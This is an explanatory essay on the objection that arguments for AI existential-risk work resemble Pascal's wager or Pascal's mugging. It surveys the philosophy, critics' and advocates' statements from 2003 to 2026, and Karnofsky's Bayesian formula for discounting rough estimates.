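# The objection that AI risk is a Pascal's wager

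## Pascal's wager, Pascal's mugging and the objection built on them

Some AI researchers, philosophers and campaigners believe that advanced artificial intelligence could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. They ask governments, donors and scientists to put money and careers into preventing it. Critics have long objected that this appeal repeats the fault of Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that an infinite reward makes belief in God the better bet, however unlikely it is that God exists. They say advocates multiply a minuscule probability by astronomical stakes (the value of all the lives that could exist in the future if humanity survives) and treat the product as a reason to act now. Later critics called this Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which a stranger promises or threatens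 something so vast that even a minute chance of it dominates the calculation. Most advocates deny that this describes their argument.

### Expected value and the wager

The expected value of an action is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* gives the example of a coin game that costs $1 to play and pays $3 on heads and nothing on tails. The player ends up either $2 ahead or $1 behind, each with probability 1/2, so the expected value of playing is (2 × 1/2) + (−1 × 1/2), or 50 cents. Not playing has an expected value of zero, so a person who values every dollar equally should play. If the prize drops to $2, the expected value of playing is also zero, and that person has no reason to prefer either choice.

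Expected value depends only on the chance multiplied by the prize. A half chance of $3 and a one-in-a-million chance of $1.5 million both have an expected value of $1.50, though many people would not regard them as the same offer. Philosophers usually measure outcomes in "utility", a number for how much someone values an outcome, and calculate expected utility in the same way.

The French mathematician Blaise Pascal, in *Pensées*, a collection of notes that editors published after his death, applied this arithmetic to religion. Reason cannot settle whether God exists, he wrote, and yet nobody can decline to bet, because a person who lives as an unbeliever has already bet against. What the believer stakes is finite: some worldly pleasures, perhaps a whole earthly life. What the believer stands to win is endless happiness. Let p be the probability that God exists, and let f₁, f₂ and f₃ stand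 for whatever finite values the other outcomes have. Then:

- expected value of wagering for God = (∞ × p) + f₁ × (1 − p) = ∞
- expected value of wagering against God = (f₂ × p) + f₃ × (1 − p) = some finite number

Believing is the better bet for any p above zero, whether it is one in two or one in a trillion. "There is no time to hesitate, you must give all," Pascal concluded. He did not offer this as evidence that God exists, and he advised the doubter to seek faith "not by increase of proofs of God" but by taming the passions and behaving as believers do. Later critics of AI risk advocacy had the irrelevance of p's size in mind, since a large enough prize seems to excuse whoever offers it from showing that it is likely.

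Philosophers have found many faults in the wager, and two of them often come up when someone compares it with a modern argument. The first comes from the infinite value. Half of infinity is still infinity, so a person who tosses a coin and wagers for God only on heads has the same infinite expected value as a person who wagers for God outright. The philosophers Antony Duff and Alan Hájek extended this argument. Someone who ignores the question and goes out for a hamburger still has some small chance of ending up a believer, and that chance times infinity is also infinite. Every possible act therefore has the same expected value, and the calculation gives no reason to choose one over another.

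The other fault is that Pascal considered only one god. Denis Diderot remarked in 1746 that an imam could reason the same way just as well. One can also imagine other gods, including one who admits only atheists to heaven, so disbelief could earn an infinite reward too. Some defenders of the wager answer that when the prizes are all infinite, one should back the most probable god. That may be right, but judging which god is most probable requires evidence, which the infinite prize was supposed to make unnecessary.

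### Yudkowsky's mugger

Both faults seem to depend on infinity. On 19 October 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, a small research charity concerned with advanced AI, published *Pascal's Mugging*, a blog post that replaced infinity with a huge finite number. In it, a stranger claims that our world is a computer simulation and that he has access to the far larger world in which it runs. He demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers "from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people (Yudkowsky, 2007).

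The number is in a notation invented by the computer scientist Donald Knuth. One caret is ordinary exponentiation, so 3^3 is 27. Each further caret repeats the operation before it, so 3^^3 is 3^(3^3), or 3^27, which is 7,625,597,484,987. 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents, all threes, that is 7,625,597,484,987 layers high. Writing it out in ordinary digits would take far more atoms than the roughly 10^80 in the known universe. The mugger's number has one more caret than that, yet a very short computer program can define it, and a person can say it in one breath.

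That mismatch between the length of a description and the size of the thing described is a problem for a respected theory of evidence. A prior is the probability that someone gives a hypothesis before considering a particular piece of evidence. Many theorists hold that simpler hypotheses should have higher priors. The best-known formal version of this idea, Solomonoff induction, measures simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that expresses the hypothesis. Each additional bit halves the prior, so a hypothesis that takes 20 bits to specify starts at 1 in 1,048,576, which looks like a severe penalty.

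The penalty is not severe enough, as Yudkowsky (2013) later explained with smaller numbers in *Pascal's Muggle*. If the mugger offers to save a googol (10^100) lives, a full statement of his claim would have to specify the laws of the outer universe and the state of mind that led him to make the offer, which could well take more than 332 bits. Since 2^−332 is about 10^−100, the penalty cancels the stake and one can refuse. But if he offers to save a googolplex lives, which is 10 raised to the power of a googol, the description would have to run to something like a googol bits to cancel the stake. That is far more bits than there are atoms in the observable universe, yet the new offer takes hardly any longer to describe than the old one. The penalty grows exponentially with the length of the description, while the stake can grow as an exponential of an exponential, or faster.

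Opposite possibilities might cancel out in the mugging, as rival gods do in the wager, because the stranger might kill the people only if he does get the money. One reader suggested this in the comments under the 2007 post, and another replied that people keep their word somewhat more often than chance. Yudkowsky had anticipated the difficulty. Someone can simply declare two infinities equal, but two finite sums cancel only if they match exactly. With 3^^^^3 lives at stake, the slightest difference between the two tiny probabilities outweighs five dollars, or even the whole Earth.

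Yudkowsky did not think that anyone should pay, and wrote that he would sooner question his own grasp of rationality than hand over the money. He worried about how an AI would respond. A person who hears the threat laughs and assumes that the mugger is a philosopher after some quick cash. But a program written to calculate complexities and multiply them by stakes has no separate common sense to overrule the result, because, he wrote, "An AI is its code." Somebody might try the mugging on such a system as a joke and find that it would sacrifice everything else to the remote chance that the threat was real. Yudkowsky had discussed a variant of the puzzle with three colleagues in the summer of 2006 without finding an answer that satisfied him, and he offered it to any philosophers among his readers as an open problem. The post does not discuss how likely an AI catastrophe is or whether anyone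 should give money to prevent one.

In December 2007, one of those colleagues, the mathematician Peter de Blanc (2007), showed in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* that the problem does not depend on meeting a mugger. He considered an agent that gives some positive probability to every computable hypothesis that fits its observations, and that sets no limit on how good or bad an outcome can be. To find an action's expected value, the agent must sum an infinite series in which each term is a hypothesis's probability times the value of the outcome under it. De Blanc built a sequence of hypotheses whose values grow like the "Busy Beaver" numbers, the largest outputs of the first *n* programs in a list. These numbers exceed any computable function infinitely often. The probabilities cannot shrink fast enough to offset this growth, because he assumed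 that they stay above a computable lower bound. Infinitely many terms therefore have a size of at least 1, and the series has no sum. The agent then has no way to rank paying the mugger against refusing, or against any other action.

De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extended the result to an agent that acts and observes over many rounds, and discussed which assumptions one might give up. The simplest is that value has no upper limit. Both proofs concern an idealised reasoner that considers every computable world. A donor or minister who weighs a few scenarios with finite stakes can always calculate an expected value, though they may still dislike the result.

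### Bostrom's dialogue

*Pascal's mugging*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), restates the puzzle without computer science. It is a three-page dialogue in the journal *Analysis*, with a footnote crediting Yudkowsky for the name. Blaise Pascal meets a mugger who has forgotten to bring a gun, and who offers to return tomorrow with double the contents of Pascal's wallet if Pascal hands it over now. Pascal refuses, and refuses again at ten times the contents. Asked how likely the mugger is to keep his promise, Pascal says perhaps 1 in 1,000, so the mugger offers 2,000 times what is in the wallet. Pascal replies that the probability falls as the promised sum rises. The wallet holds 10 livres, and he thinks a man in an alley is much less likely to deliver 20,000 livres than 100.

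So the mugger changes currency. He claims to come from the Seventh Dimension and to have magic that can supply any finite quantity of happy days. Pascal, who values 2,000 happy days at exactly twice 1,000 and rejects both risk aversion and any discount for distant benefits, puts the chance that such powers exist at one in a quadrillion (10^15). The chance that the mugger has them and will also use them to keep any promise he makes, however extravagant, Pascal puts at one in 10 quadrillion. The two agree that the 10 livres are worth one happy day. An offer of 10 quadrillion extra days would then be exactly fair, and the mugger generously offers 1,000 quadrillion:

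- expected gain: 1,000 quadrillion days × 1/(10 quadrillion) = 100 days
- price: 1 day
- surplus: 99 days, which the mugger calls "nearly 100"

Pascal admits to some doubts about infinite values. The mugger assures him that his powers are finite. Pascal can see no flaw in the mathematics, so he gives him the wallet.

Pascal loses his wallet because he commits to a probability before he hears how much the mugger will promise. While they discuss money, he lowers his probability as the promised sum rises, and this protects him. When they turn to happy days, he gives one probability for any promise the mugger might make, so the mugger only has to name a big enough number. Yudkowsky complained in 2013 that Bostrom's figures were too small to show the original problem, since he would give a random person's claim to such powers a probability below 1 in 10^18. At that probability, the offer of 1,000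 quadrillion (10^18) happy days has an expected value of less than one happy day. The mugger could raise his offer, but as long as the numbers are merely astronomical, a sceptic can refuse by assigning a lower probability. If the offer is 3^^^^3 lives, a sceptic whose prior is based on description length can't assign a probability low enough to refuse.

Arguments about AI involve astronomical numbers, but even a count of every life that the reachable universe could support is far smaller than a googolplex. In popular use, "Pascal's mugging" has moved away from Yudkowsky's technical problem, a change he later regretted. It now means roughly what happens to Pascal in the alley, where someone with a large number and no evidence persuades a careful person to hand over money.

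### The objection in premises

The same kind of argument had appeared in disputes over other technologies. In 1978 the philosopher Stephen Stich criticised an argument for banning all recombinant DNA research. He attributed it to a writer named Mazzocchi, and it held that the research might create a killer bacterium against which humans are helpless, and that even the smallest possibility of this justified a ban. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts the argument among the descendants of Pascal's wager, with an infinitely bad outcome in place of an infinitely good one.

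Applied to AI, and set out so that one can see where to disagree, the objection runs:

1. The probability is tiny.
2. The stakes do all the work. If the stakes were of ordinary size, so small a probability would not justify the cost of acting.
3. People should reject arguments in which enormous stakes make up for a tiny probability, just as Pascal should have kept his wallet.
4. Therefore people should reject the case for work on AI risk.

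If the three premises are true, the conclusion follows. But it doesn't settle whether AI is safe, and it doesn't count against a different case for the same work that relies on a larger probability or more modest stakes. The premises need different kinds of support. Only evidence about AI, and about what people can do to make it safer, can show that the probability is tiny. To show that the case depends entirely on the size of the stakes, a critic has to look at what the advocates wrote and ask whether the lives of people already born would be reason enough for the work.

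The mugging bears only on the rule that such arguments should be rejected, and it supports that rule less firmly than the comic dialogue suggests. Nearly everyone agrees that Pascal should keep his wallet, but they may have different reasons. Perhaps a probability of one in 10 quadrillion is too small to act on, whatever the prize. Or perhaps Pascal should refuse because the mugger has an obvious motive to lie, offers no evidence, and chooses his number to get the answer he wants. The first reason would count against any long shot with a large enough prize. The second would count against an argument about AI risk only if that argument also lacked evidence and used a number chosen to get the desired answer.

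### Three probabilities

"The probability is tiny" is also incomplete, because it does not specify the event. The phrase could refer to at least three probabilities. The first is the baseline risk, often called p(doom), which is the probability that an AI catastrophe happens. The second is the probability that an organised effort, such as a field of research or a programme of regulation, prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. The third is the individual's difference-making probability, which is the probability that one person's share of that effort, such as a career or a donation, decides the outcome.

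Invented figures show how far apart they can lie. Say that the baseline risk is 1 in 10, and that a serious worldwide effort would avert one in ten of the catastrophes that would otherwise occur. The effort then has a 1 in 100 chance of turning a catastrophe into a safe outcome. If 10,000 people contribute equally and each carries an equal part of that chance, one person's contribution decides the matter with a probability of 1 in a million. A donor who pays for one ten-thousandth of one such career has a chance of 1 in 10 billion. A critic who looks at the donor and an advocate who looks at the baseline can both be right about their numbers while they flatly contradict each other about whether "the probability" is tiny. (Even the donor's chance is a million times greater than the one on which Bostrom's Pascal gave up his wallet.)

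In this example, a career costs far less than the worldwide effort and a donation far less than a career, but the probability falls in the same proportion, so the expected value per dollar is the same at every level. Someone who relies on expected value alone will therefore reach the same verdict for the donor as for the whole programme. Only someone who distrusts small probabilities as such can approve of the programme and still advise each donor to keep the money, and that person needs to explain who would then fund it.

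The philosopher Elliott Thornley's *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* (2026) uses another stranger in an alley to distinguish the chance of a bad outcome from the chance that one person can change it. God will toss a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven on heads and to hell on tails. The stranger offers to make the coin land heads in exchange for a passer-by's wallet. This is still a mugging even though the chance of hell is 50 per cent, because the chance that handing over the wallet would change the result is negligible. In Thornley's view, an advocate who answers the objection only by citing a high p(doom) makes the same mistake as a stranger who defends his offer by citing the 50 per cent chance of hell. However, Thornley also thinks that an individual's real chance of affecting the outcome of AI development is high enough to escape the comparison.

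A commenter on Thornley's LessWrong post replied that many of these arguments are about whether society, or the United States, should take some step, not whether "I" should work on the problem. In that setting, people usually assume that a government can greatly reduce the risk, so a high baseline risk would be enough to defeat the charge of Pascalian reasoning. The two positions are compatible, because a legislature voting on a safety law and a graduate student considering a research career each have to estimate how much their own decision would change the risk.

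## The critics' case that tiny chances were multiplied by enormous stakes

Critics who compare AI risk advocates to Pascal's mugger can cite published statements. Some of the most quotable come from Nick Bostrom, who also wrote the dialogue in which Pascal gives the mugger his wallet.

### The numbers that invited the charge

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many potential lives humanity loses by delaying space settlement. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10^13 stars. An advanced civilisation might draw 10^42 computing operations per second from each star, and simulating a human mind might take 10^17. The supercluster could then support 10^38 minds at a time, so each century of delay would lose about 10^38 potential lives, or roughly 10^29 every second. For readers who doubt that a simulated person counts,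 he repeated the calculation with 10 billion biological humans around each star and still found a loss of more than ten trillion potential lives a second.

Bostrom concluded from these figures that reducing existential risk matters more than speeding up technology, even though the figures seem to call for speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of some decades loses a minute share of the future, while extinction loses all of it. He calculated that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years, since 1 per cent of a billion years is 10 million. For a utilitarian, who judges actions by the total well-being they produce, "even the slightest effect" on the chance of settling space therefore outweighs any effect on the date.

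The phrase "the slightest effect" resembles the mugger's argument, and a later passage comes closer still. Bostrom considers whether people already alive might live long enough to benefit from space settlement, and thinks it rash to put the chance of the necessary breakthroughs below about 1 per cent. "A long shot it may be," he writes, but the prize could make up for the poor odds. Still, 1 in 100 is a far better chance than Pascal gave the mugger, and "the slightest effect" comes from a comparison of two ways to help the future, safety and speed. The paper does not estimate how likely an AI catastrophe is, or how much anyone could do about it.

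Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) contains a sentence that critics have quoted repeatedly. It starts from an estimate that the future could hold 10^52 lives of a century each, if humanity spreads between the stars and learns to run human minds on computers. Even if that estimate has only a 1 per cent chance of being correct, he wrote, lowering existential risk by "one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point" does a hundred billion times more expected good than saving a billion people. The multiplication runs:

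- expected lives at stake: 10^52 × 1/100 = 10^50
- reduction in risk: 10^−9 × 10^−9 × 10^−2 = 10^−20
- expected lives saved: 10^50 × 10^−20 = 10^30

Bostrom's figure of a hundred billion times a billion is 10^20, which understates the result of his own assumptions by a factor of ten billion. His conclusion survives because the error makes his claim more modest. But a critic may find it disturbing that such a large error makes no difference, because it is then hard to see what evidence about probabilities could change the conclusion.

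The same paper has a calculation that leaves out space travel and simulated minds. If a billion people live on Earth at any one time for a billion years, and each lives for a century, there will be 10^16 lives. Lowering the risk by a millionth of one percentage point, or 10^−8, then saves a hundred million expected lives. The stakes here are smaller by a factor of 10^36, but a reduction too small for anyone to measure still outweighs almost any ordinary good deed.

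One critic later recast the larger calculation as a choice between two red buttons. The first saves a billion living people from electrocution, and the second lowers the probability of existential catastrophe by a barely noticeable amount. Bostrom's arithmetic favours the second button, and many people will find that repellent. Their reaction is a reason for them to doubt the rule of multiplying probabilities by stakes without limit. But it isn't evidence about how likely an AI catastrophe is, since a large risk can be reduced by a tiny amount just as a small one can.

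### Weak evidence and long chains of assumptions

Critics were making the complaint before that 2013 paper appeared in print. Many of them wrote on LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky founded, and criticized the Singularity Institute. Anna Salamon, a researcher there, had estimated in a talk how many lives a dollar could save. Alexander Kruel, a blogger who used the name XiXiDu, published a series of critiques on LessWrong and elsewhere between 2011 and 2013. In *Should we discount extraordinary implications?* he urged readers not to let the scope of a conclusion make up for its low probability. Yudkowsky had written that he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than pay the mugger. Kruel thought people should be just as suspicious of any calculation that implied they should give up most of what they otherwise value.

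Kruel contrasted AI with asteroids, which have struck the Earth and left evidence. He thought the case for worrying about AI rested on extrapolation alone, and that because no observation could count against it, large enough stakes could outweigh any amount of reasonable doubt. He also asked where such reasoning would stop. By the same argument, if researchers built a "friendly" AI, one that reliably serves human values, people should then give it their share of the universe's resources in case it found a way to outlive the universe. There would always be some larger prize, and no other human purpose could compete with it.

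Yet in the discussion under the post, Kruel agreed that badly made AI had at least a 20 per cent probability of wiping out humanity. He distrusted ranking charities by the value of everything that might follow from success, which could let the fate of a distant supercluster outweigh the extinction of most species on Earth. Citing a high p(doom) therefore does not answer his objection.

Yudkowsky answered that anyone who rejects a conclusion should be able to say which premise or step is wrong. Kruel admitted that he could not. Another commenter defended him by citing perpetual motion machines, which people can safely reject without finding the flaw in each design. But that rejection is safe because physics gives an independent reason to expect every such machine to fail. Pascal's mugging shows that one argument with enormous stakes leads to an absurd conclusion, which is a much weaker reason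 to dismiss another such argument.

To find the argument's weak steps, Kruel listed in *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving* five premises behind the scenario that then worried the Institute most, in which an AI rapidly rewrites itself into something far more intelligent than people. Such self-improvement has to be logically possible, physically possible, economically feasible, what happens by default, and fast. The case for donating to the Institute needed four more premises: the Institute could solve the problem, its research would not bring dangerous AI closer, a half-successful attempt would not produce something worse than extinction, and it made sense to give money now. Kruel wrote the probability of each conclusion as the probability that all its premises are true.

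He did not assign probabilities to the premises, but hypothetical figures show how a person could find each of the nine fairly plausible even though they are unlikely to all be true. If each has a probability of 80 per cent given the ones before it, the probability that all nine are true is about 13 per cent. At 50 per cent each, it is 1 in 512.

Multiplying probabilities in this way can also make the risk look too small. Whatever is physically possible is also logically possible, so a reader who discounts for both counts the same doubt twice. The first five premises also describe only one route to disaster. Slower routes would not need all of them, and each separate route adds to the total risk. Kruel also assumed that an AI's makers could read its plans in its algorithms, since an artificial agent "is not a black box". That argument is weaker now, because developers train today's leading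 systems instead of writing out their reasoning by hand, and can interpret the result only in part. His point about charities is stronger. If one danger has a probability of 60 per cent and another has 10 per cent, the less likely danger is still the better cause when people are more than six times as likely to solve it.

In May 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote a long post on LessWrong explaining why he would not recommend the Singularity Institute to donors. He reported that he had heard the Pascalian argument in person, but most of the post concerned AI design and the Institute's competence. He expected advanced AI to work as a tool, much as Google Maps displays a route without driving the car. He saw an over 90 per cent chance that the Institute's distinction between "friendly" and "unfriendly" goals would turn out to be meaningless, irrelevant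 or unimportant.

Near the end, under the heading "But if there's even a chance …", Karnofsky addressed an argument he often heard from the Institute's supporters. Even if its arguments were weak and its staff less capable than one would like, they said, its goal mattered so much that it would be "a good investment even at a tiny probability of success". Karnofsky called this a form of Pascal's mugging and referred readers to his earlier essays arguing for discounting rough estimates. He later recalled that for some time he had thought his main disagreement with most of those supporters was about how to handle such cases.

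Karnofsky's testimony is good evidence that people used the argument, but it doesn't show that the Institute did. He noted that the Institute's most prominent figures, including Yudkowsky, rejected it. He also thought that reducing the risk of human extinction was a promising cause, and suggested that donors who cared about it set money aside until a better organisation came along. His estimate allowed up to a one in ten chance that the Institute's central concept would matter, which is too high for a Pascal's wager. He declined to recommend the Institute mainly because he doubted that it would help and feared that it might make things worse.

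That summer the computer scientist Nick Szabo (2012) argued in *Beware Pascal's Scams* that outside lotteries, where the odds are known, people usually arrive at a low probability because they have little or poor evidence. With such evidence, they can seldom tell a 1 in 1,000 chance from a 1 in a billion chance. If the prize is $1 billion, the first would justify nearly $1 million worth of effort and the second only a dollar's worth.

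Szabo confirmed in the comments on his essay that he had "singularitarians" in mind, people who expect machine intelligence to transform the world, and he counted the economist Robin Hanson among them. He had earlier objected that anyone can easily invent a half-plausible catastrophe, while refuting one may take years, if it is possible at all. He did not see why sceptics should have to either refute each one or pay to prevent it.

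But poor evidence does not by itself bring the value of the bet down to a dollar. Suppose Szabo's gambler thinks the true odds are equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a billion. The average is about 1 in 2,000, so the bet is still worth about $500,000. To bring the value near a dollar, Szabo needs a reason to think the higher figure is inflated.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of the essay argued that people who hear about a danger for the first time go from giving it no probability to giving it some, and that they drift towards even odds when they have little information and only two possibilities to consider. If whoever describes the danger also wants their money, the danger is not a random sample of the things that might go wrong. On this account, an argument can be Pascalian even when its author sincerely believes that the catastrophe is likely, because the fault lies in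 how the author arrived at the probability. Another commenter argued that poor evidence is no better a basis for a probability of one in a billion than for one in ten. We can be sure that a perpetual motion machine will fail because we know a great deal of physics, but nobody had comparable knowledge that making AI safe was impossible, or even extremely hard.

### The objection reaches the general press

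Dylan Matthews took the argument to a much larger audience in August 2015, in an article for the news site Vox. He had spent a weekend at Google's offices in Mountain View, California, at a conference on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out which ways of helping others do the most good. NextBillion's *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015) reprinted the opening of the article, in which a speaker on stage tells the audience that they are all trying to save the world. Matthews shared the movement's aims, but he worried that it was shifting from fighting global poverty towards preventing an AI apocalypse by "funding computer science research" (quoted in *Effective altruism is a big tent*, a reply from within the movement).

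*My Expected Value Is Bigger Than Yours* (Ball, 2021) reproduces a common response Matthews got when he raised doubts. People told him that even a "very, very, very small likelihood" of reducing AI risk beats fighting poverty, because it makes the existence of 10^52 future people infinitesimally more likely. Matthews replied with the example of a wizard who says humanity will go extinct unless someone gives him $10 for a magic spell. A listener might put the chance that the wizard is right at far less than one in a quadrillion, but by the same reasoning should still pay, because the expected gain is 10^32 lives.

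Of all the early critics' reports, this one fits the objection best. The attendees gave a tiny probability, relied on the size of the future to make up for it, and drew a practical conclusion about where money should go. Their probability was the chance that the work succeeds, which is the one that matters to a donor. Matthews was summarising a weekend of conversations, and he did not say that the movement's leading thinkers would have put it that way. *A response to Matthews on AI risk* criticises errors in his facts and background research, but even it accepts that conference-goers said such things and that he was reasonable to recognise an argument from arbitrarily small probabilities.

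Matthews also complained that the probabilities in these calculations are "literally just made up", a remark that Slate Star Codex's *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015) quoted before disputing it. With 10^52 lives at stake, a donation that lowers the risk by one part in 10^40 saves a trillion expected lives, while one that lowers it by one part in 10^60 saves a hundred-millionth of a life. The choice of figure therefore decides whether the donation is extraordinarily worthwhile or a waste of money. Nobody has evidence that could show which figure is right, or that the donation doesn't raise the risk by a similar amount. The complaint is strongest against probabilities this small. It is weaker against a claim that a catastrophe has a one in ten chance, because an estimate that high is unlikely to be wrong by twenty orders of magnitude.

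### Catastrophe on either side

Many of these critics wanted donors to keep their money or spend it on something else. The philosopher Derek Leben, in *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager* (2020), asked instead whether humanity should build general AI at all. He began with the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. In 2008 the chemist Otto Rössler went to court over the possibility that it would create a black hole that destroyed the Earth. Most physicists thought this extremely unlikely, but none declared it impossible. Leben asked how probable human extinction must be before it outweighs the benefits of an experiment.

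Leben gave a Pascalian answer with three premises: a plausible chance of an infinite loss outweighs any finite benefit, the destruction of humanity by AI would be an infinite loss, and there is a plausible chance that AI will destroy humanity. He concluded that nobody should build it. The word "plausible" excludes muggers, wizards and perhaps Rössler's black hole, but Leben thought AI risk was plausible because he found the case for a substantial risk convincing. However, the argument depends entirely on where the threshold for plausibility lies, and he did not specify it. The end of humanity would count for nothing if its probability were just below the threshold, but would outweigh the abolition of poverty and disease if it were just above.

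Leben's reply adapts the old objection that Pascal considered only one god. Humanity might face some other threat that only a superintelligent AI could help it survive, in which case refusing to build AI would also lead to extinction. If both possibilities are plausible, he concluded, the two infinite losses cancel out, and AI should be built for its ordinary benefits.

But infinite losses do not cancel. If building AI and not building it both have an expected value of minus infinity, the difference between them is undefined, and finite benefits cannot settle the choice. Duff and Hájek found the same problem in Pascal's original wager. Finite stakes make the comparison possible, but the two risks then no longer automatically balance. Suppose extinction would mean a loss of V, and that it happens with probability *a* if humanity builds AI and probability *b* if it doesn't. Counting only extinction,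 the advantage of building AI is (*b* − *a*) × V. When V is astronomical, ending poverty or boredom can change the decision only if *a* and *b* are almost exactly equal, and nobody has shown that they are. Humanity can also postpone AI until it knows how to build it more safely, which might lower *a* a good deal while raising *b* only slightly.

The rival-gods reply has the same difficulty when used against work on AI risk. Safety research might backfire, as Kruel and Karnofsky both feared, but that possibility alone doesn't cancel the possible benefit. A critic has to give some reason to think that harm is about as likely as help.

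### The charge in 2025 and 2026

Some of today's advocates are very hard to accuse of relying on tiny probabilities. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title presents the danger as far more than a remote possibility. Critics who think the book's claims are baseless have to attack the evidence directly. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) did so two months later in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. The three run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate human work, and they were responding to people who say that the company's work will destroy the world. They objected that the AI safety community has no standard argument to answer, and that no observation could refute its stories of doom.

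This argument shares Kruel and Szabo's demand for evidence that could count against the theory, but leaves out their point about small probabilities and enormous stakes. An unfalsifiable prediction would be a poor guide to action even if it concerned only a hundred deaths. One reader replied that the essay accepts only empirical evidence, when theoretical arguments can also give grounds for belief. That dispute is about how to predict something that has never happened, and Pascal's wager has little bearing on it.

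The accusation of Pascalian reasoning has shifted from the chance of a catastrophe to the chance that one person's effort would help prevent it. In 2012 a critic could dismiss the Singularity Institute by calling its scenario far-fetched. Thornley's 2026 version, with the stranger and God's coin, applies even if the scenario is likely, because it concerns the difference that one more donation or career would make.

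A passage in the Effective Altruism Forum's *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* gives a more technical reason for distrust, the optimizer's curse. Suppose a donor estimates the value of a hundred projects, guessing too high for some and too low for others, and funds the one with the highest estimate. That project is probably good, but the donor has probably overestimated its value, because overestimated projects tend to rank higher. The vaguer the estimates, the larger the expected disappointment. Speculative work on AI is more exposed to this than, say, handing out mosquito nets, whose effects researchers can measure. Unlike the wizard example, though, the curse gives a donor no reason to dismiss a project outright. The donor should instead lower the estimate by an amount that depends on how uncertain it was to begin with.

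## Karnofsky's argument for discounting rough estimates

Holden Karnofsky had proposed a formula for such an adjustment in GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (August 2011), nine months before his post about the Singularity Institute. The essay is the most technical of the early objections to arguments from tiny chances, and it grew out of a dispute about treating intestinal worms. In a 2010 exchange with GiveWell, Will Crouch (now William MacAskill) of Giving What We Can, a group that promotes effective giving, defended a charity that spent about 74 per cent of its money on deworming programmes. A published estimate put the cost of deworming at $3.40 per year of healthy life gained. Crouch argued that even if the charity wasted the rest of its money, the cost would only rise to $4.60, which was still excellent, but Karnofsky doubted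 the $3.40 estimate itself.

Some people had told Karnofsky that "any imaginable probability of success" made preventing human extinction the best cause. He thought that they and Crouch had made the same mistake of taking a very rough estimate, noting that it was as likely to be too low as too high, and treating it as the expected value. Karnofsky denied that a rough estimate is an expected value, even when it is unbiased. He did not object to maximising expected value, as several readers pointed out and he confirmed.

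Karnofsky argued that people would do strange things if they took rough estimates at face value. Someone who could save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but who guessed wildly that $1,000 of medical research would save two lives, would have to let the child drown. Charities would have no reason to publish their results, since donors would reward a high estimate even if little evidence supported it. Karnofsky trusted these intuitive objections more than his mathematical argument, and wrote that he would probably keep them even if the mathematics turned out to be flawed.

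### From restaurants to a formula

His simplest example is a choice between two restaurants. One is new and has 3 reviews averaging 5 stars, and the other has 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second rating more, though the first is higher. The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate dealt with this problem by adding ten imaginary reviews to every beer's total, each with the site's average score of 3.66. If a restaurant guide did the same, the ratings would be:

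- new restaurant: (3 × 5 + 10 × 3.66) / 13 = 3.97
- older restaurant: (200 × 4.75 + 10 × 3.66) / 210 = 4.70

The ten imaginary reviews act as a prior, keeping a rating near the average until there are enough real reviews to move it. BeerAdvocate gave no formal reason for choosing ten, and Karnofsky recalled that its rankings had changed dramatically when it lowered the number. The choice hardly matters for the two restaurants, because even one imaginary review would put the older restaurant ahead.

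A charity's estimated value comes with no count of reviews, so Karnofsky needed another way to measure how much to trust it. He asked Dario Amodei, who is now the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, to work out the mathematics. Amodei assumed that the true values of possible projects follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and that the errors in people's estimates do too. The variance of each curve (the square of its standard deviation) measures how widely it spreads. Bayes's rule then gives an adjusted value that is an average of the prior mean and the estimate, with each weighted by the inverse of its variance:

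- adjusted value = (prior mean / prior variance + estimate / error variance) ÷ (1 / prior variance + 1 / error variance)

The derivation is short if the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Let *v* be a project's true value, X the estimate, and *s* the standard deviation of the estimate's error. The probability density of *v*, given the estimate, is proportional to e^(−v²/2) × e^(−(X−v)²/2s²). The first factor favours values near 0 and the second favours values near X. Their product is another bell curve, whose mean is at its peak. The slope is zero there, so v = (X − v)/s², which rearranges to:

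- adjusted value = X / (s² + 1)

If an estimate of 10 has an error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the adjusted value is 9.9, so a donor can take the estimate almost literally. With a standard deviation of 1, the adjusted value is 5, and with a standard deviation of 10, it is about 0.1.

### Why the mugger's threat shrinks as it grows

Karnofsky then assumed that a mugger's figure is so rough that the true value could easily be zero or twice what he claims. The error *s* is then as large as the estimate X, so the adjusted value is X/(X² + 1). Karnofsky compared this with a common form of caution, which is to assume a 99.99 per cent chance that the claim is worthless and multiply the claimed value by the remaining 0.01 per cent.

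| Claimed value X | Adjusted value, X/(X² + 1) | Value after a flat 99.99 per cent discount |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.0001 |
| 10 | 0.099 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 100 |

The flat discount is harsher than Karnofsky's formula for claims below about 100, but it takes the same fraction off every claim, so a mugger can always overcome it by naming a larger number. Under Karnofsky's formula, once a claim exceeds 1, making it larger makes it worth less. He thought this matched common sense, since a threat to harm one person is more believable than a threat to harm 100, and far more believable than a threat to harm 3^^^3.

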